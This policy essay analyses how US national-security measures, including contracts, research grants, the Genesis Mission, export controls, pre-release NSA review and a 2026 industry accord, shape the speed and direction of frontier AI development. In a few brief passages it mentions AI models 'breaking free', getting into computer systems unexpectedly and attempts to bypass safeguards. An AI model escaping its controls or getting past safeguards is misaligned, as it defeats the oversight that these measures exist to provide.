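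Politicians also claim credit for private investment. At a White House dinner in September 2025, President Donald Trump asked technology executives how much they would invest in the United States by 2028. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at least $600 billion and Sundar Pichai of Google said $250 billion, according to Sabq's *"عشاء عمل عالي الذكاء".. أقوى 18 رئيسًا لشركات التقنية على مائدة ترامب*. A microphone then picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he hadn't been sure what number Trump wanted. Pledges like these are poor evidence that the companies invested more than they would have anyway.

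### Research funding

Governments can also pay for research directly. That money might replace what companies would have spent themselves (crowding out) or lead them to spend more of their own (crowding in).

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested whether companies spent more of their own money on research in the year after their government increased research funding for their industry. It compared 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009.

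Simply comparing public and private research spending could mislead. If a government gave more to aerospace because aerospace companies were already thriving, both would rise together even if the public money achieved nothing. The researchers therefore looked for changes in funding that had little to do with how an industry was doing. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change a country's total defence research budget, and some industries, such as aerospace, always depend on that budget more than others, such as textiles. The researchers used these two facts to predict how much defence research money each industry would get, and counted only the part of public funding that moved with the prediction.

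Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research by about 5%, an effect known as crowding in. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. In a separate sample of about 12,600 French firms, a 10% rise in a firm's public funding was associated with only a 1.2% rise in its own spending, and the data do not quite rule out zero. Moretti and colleagues kept their headline estimate of 5% to 6% in the version they published in 2025.

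The evidence on whether defence purchases increase private research is mixed. Moretti and colleagues found no link between defence procurement other than research and private research spending. But they also cite work by Mirko Draca, who found that American firms with growing defence contracts did more research and filed more patents.

None of these estimates transfers easily to frontier AI. At the sample's average values, an extra public dollar brought in about $6 of private research spending, which implies that companies were already funding nearly 12 times as much research as governments were. If a frontier developer spends 1,000 times as much as the government gives it, the same percentages would mean that one public dollar attracts more than $500. That figure is not credible, because the estimate describes industries where public money is a noticeable share of total research funding.

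The likely reasons for crowding in are also weaker in frontier AI. Public money can pay for a laboratory that a company could not afford, or help a firm that cannot borrow. Large AI developers already have laboratories and raise tens of billions of dollars from investors. They are short of chips, electricity and experienced researchers, and a government that funds more projects may only increase competition for those.

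University groups and small companies are closer to the firms in the study, so research grants could well speed up their work. Some of the benefit would go abroad. Moretti and colleagues found that public research money in one country raised private research in the same industry in other countries, especially those with similar technology. China was not in their sample, but American officials who fund open research to stay ahead of China should expect Chinese developers to read the results.

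### Genesis and a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025).

The Manhattan Project had one goal, whereas the Energy Department's Genesis Mission began with 26, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* by IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP found that most of the early money came from existing budgets. The department had awarded $320 million for a shared platform of data, models and computers, and had offered another $294 million for work on the 26 challenges.

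In July 2026 the administration announced a much larger figure. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments by more than 15 agencies, to be made through grants, datasets and research facilities. Skinner (2026) instead attributes "up to $5 billion" to 278 Energy Department awards announced the same day. The two accounts may describe the same money differently, and the White House did not say over what period the money would be spent. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, and companies lead only 19.

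Most of this is not frontier development. The White House lists challenges such as finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid and speeding up the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. Scientists will train specialised models for some of them. The microelectronics challenge is the most likely to affect frontier AI, since more efficient chips would make all training cheaper, but such research takes years to reach production.

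Companies also help the government, in effect lending it frontier AI for its science programme. The Department of Energy (2026) says its partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to foundation models.

Congress may not support a larger effort. Trump asked to move $1.2 billion from the Energy Department's Office of Science to a new AI and quantum office, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The House spending bill gave the Office of Science more than Trump had requested and gave the new office nothing.

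A real Manhattan Project for AI would be a different case. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding one to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. There is no public sign that Congress has started one.

The original project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, according to a 2009 comparison by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service. The same share today would be about $125 billion. By the method used above for purchases, spending that much would bring AI forward by a little over three months, or by nearly two years if only a tenth of private investment advances the frontier. Using a different method, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project could put the growth of training runs about two years ahead of schedule.

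A government could speed up AI development mainly by pooling chips from several rival companies for one training run, which those companies would never do by themselves. But government involvement could also slow development. Researchers would need security clearances, which many foreign-born staff could not get, and secrecy would stop teams from learning from each other's published work. Merging the developers would also end the competition that now drives them.

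### Land, power and permits

A frontier data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and companies often wait longer for power than for chips. By getting data centres running sooner, the state could therefore speed up AI development much more than it does through its purchases.

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both tried to speed up AI development by making data centres easier to build. In January 2025 Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to offer federal land for AI data centres. In July 2025 Trump replaced that order with one meant to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need at least 100 megawatts of new power. The Energy Department then picked four of its sites for development, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

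If these measures gave companies 10% more computing capacity by a given date, they would bring progress forward by about two months, at 77% growth a year. Nobody has shown that the true figure is close to 10%. Most data centres stand on private land, and states, utilities and local councils control much of what they need. xAI said it built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, in a disused factory rather than on a federal site.

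National security is also only one reason for these policies. Trump wants investment and jobs, and the companies would have lobbied for faster permits anyway. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* explains that opposition comes mainly from people who live near the sites and worry about electricity bills. The security argument may help the federal government override these residents, but no study has measured how often it does.

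### Export controls

Export controls work on the other side of the comparison. They can improve a state's relative advantage without making its own developers any faster.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and there is good evidence that this constrained Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China's small share of new computing capacity since 2022 is further evidence. However, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and Chinese developers were already behind before the controls, so the controls explain only part of the gap, and how much is unknown.

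The controls may also have helped China build a rival chip industry. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use Huawei's worse ones. Once it can't, Huawei gains customers who fund its next design and find faults in its chips. In May 2024 China set up a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But Beijing had set targets for making its own chips years before the controls, so some of this would have happened anyway. The controls help the United States more if the technology matters soon than if China has a decade to catch up.

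The effect of export controls on American developers is unclear. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China are available to American buyers, which helps while supply is short. But Nvidia also loses revenue it could have spent on research. A government can also use the same power against its own companies, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The race as an argument against rules

A rule that slows American AI developers but doesn't apply to Chinese ones shrinks the American lead over China. American officials use this argument against almost any regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against individual states' AI laws, on the grounds that American companies had to be free of cumbersome rules to win. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating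 them.

In September 2026 some developers called for AI development to be slowed. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans.

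Trump blamed such worries on "negative forces" and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, Hindustan Times reported. He has also ruled out federal regulation, even though some industry leaders requested it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. In December he still maintained that nobody could slow AI, iDNES.cz (2026) reported.

The race argument is sound, but only against rules that would slow developers down a lot. Requiring developers to report a break-in within three days would hardly delay a training run. Even a pause need not give China the lead. If Chinese models trail by seven months, American developers could all stop for two months and still be about five months ahead. But they could do that only once or twice, and they would have to be confident that China was not secretly holding better models.

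Slowing American AI developers may also slow Chinese developers, who learn from them. The United States would then lose less of its lead than if Chinese developers could keep advancing on their own.

There are also reasons to be wary of the companies, since a slowdown agreed among the leading developers would protect them from competitors and save them money. Plaintiffs, possibly customers, have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The government could remove that legal risk by supervising an agreement, but it has shown no interest in doing so.

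Nobody knows how much the argument that the US is racing China has sped up AI development. Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, but that order had required developers to report large training runs, not to limit them. Any larger effect comes from laws that Congress might have passed but didn't. Business lobbying and a general dislike of regulation would have hindered those laws even without competition from China.

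### Review before release

The administration has also given itself ways to delay a model. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. It directs officials to create a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

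A developer can then choose to ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. It can also give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait longer.

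Trump ruled out reading his order as a licensing scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order's review process could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, if officials define "covered" too narrowly, or if the review is too short. The order also provided no new funding.

A review of this kind delays releases more than it slows development. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months. If officials examine each one for 30 days, every release comes a month later, but the developer trains the next model during the review and still finishes one every four months. Development would slow only if the developer waited for the results before continuing, or lost so many sales that it had to cut its budget.

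The review also gives the NSA the early access that members of Congress had wanted it to have, so the same 30 days serve both safety and relative advantage.

Ten days after Trump signed this voluntary order, the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such compulsory measures affect companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer might join the voluntary scheme to avoid the same treatment, but it might also hesitate to show officials a dangerous ability that could lead them to block the model.

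### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on what their models do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors to oversee both. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring note that the accord has no legal force and says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

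Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. Its job, he said, is to make sure "that America continues to lead the World" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton chairs the force, and his vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the consequences of excessive regulation, so its report is due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its charter has it consider whether the law should require developers to report break-ins and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that its members are meant to avoid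 burdens that hinder competition.

Members of the group met representatives of all six signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
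| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By January, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, though perhaps not what the auditor found. The published list does not limit how fast a company may train models or how capable those models may become. The White House also did not say what would happen to a company that missed a date. A company might delay a release if an auditor found a serious problem, but that would be its own decision.

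### Customer, promoter and overseer

Emil Michael buys AI for the Pentagon. He also wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he now helps lead a group meant both to keep America ahead in AI and to assess the dangers of doing so. Anthropic sends people to meetings with the group while fighting the Pentagon in court.

The NSA has a similar mix of duties. If an unreleased model can break into a widely used firewall, the agency's defenders would want the flaw fixed, its spies might want to exploit it, and its director has to judge how dangerous the model is. An official balancing these duties may decide sensibly, but outsiders can't tell which duty took priority.

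Congress has dealt with such a conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics complained that it usually put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress voted to split it up and give safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

There is a case for keeping the roles of customer and regulator together. Few people outside the NSA understand advanced cyberattacks well enough to test for them, and a customer can demand safeguards that a regulator has no legal power to require. Separate agencies can also come to serve the industry they oversee. But a customer can only influence companies that want its business, and it tends to demand safeguards that protect itself. The Pentagon might insist on a model that foreign spies can't steal but care much less about whether the public version helps criminals.

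Companies have mixed motives too. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that companies were offering the administration ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". A developer that hopes for a contract may cooperate more with safety officials, but it may also tell them what they want to hear.

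### How good the evidence is for each channel

The channels with the best evidence are not the ones that could matter most.

| Channel | Effect on the speed of development | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Hours or days | Strong, unless secret contracts are enormous |
| Export controls | Slow Chinese developers by an unknown amount; effect on American ones unclear | Good on the chip shortage, weak on the delay it caused |
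| Research funding | Probably small at the frontier, larger for universities and small firms | Good, but from other industries |
| Review before release | Delays release by up to 30 days, with little effect on training | Clear on the rules, thin on how officials apply them |
| Land, power and permits | Possibly weeks or months | Weak |
| Opposition to regulation | Possibly the largest effect so far | Weak, because it depends on laws that nobody passed |
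| A Manhattan Project for AI | None yet; perhaps months to two years | Rough calculations about a programme that does not exist |

The first row is the most certain. If national security makes frontier AI arrive much sooner, it does so mainly through policies on power, chips and regulation. Reversing those policies while keeping the Pentagon's AI contracts would probably change the pace of development far more than ending every contract while keeping the policies.

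Two effects could change this ranking. Investors may put more money into developers because they expect the government to protect such important companies from failure. Governments may also race harder because they see each other doing so, which would expand the policies above over time. Both effects are plausible, but there is no reliable estimate of the size of either.

### Direction rather than speed

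There is better evidence that states change what developers work on than that they speed up the work. Anthropic built Claude Gov because agencies wanted it. OpenAI agreed to place engineers with military units, and several developers have adapted their products to run on networks cut off from the internet. In China, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities after the government proposed its export ban. Few ordinary customers would have paid for or wanted these changes.

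Executive Order 14409 also encourages work on cyber defence. Trump ordered a Treasury-led clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily share the work of finding and fixing software flaws. He also asked officials to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. If this works, developers will put more effort into defence, and hospitals and utilities will have fixed more of their software flaws by the time criminals have similar models.

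The way a government runs research competitions also affects the innovation it gets. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of US Air Force competition that ran at the same time. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the product it wanted, while in open ones, firms proposed their own ideas. Winning an open competition led firms to produce more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt their technology. Winning a conventional one had no effect on new technology but made firms more likely to stay locked into the programme.

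Those firms were mostly far smaller than OpenAI or Google, so the result may not hold for frontier developers. But it suggests that an agency that specifies every feature of a military model could end up with something no one else will use. Such custom work also takes engineers away from developing more advanced models. Anthropic engineers reportedly spent time inside the NSA adapting Mythos, time they could not spend on its successor.
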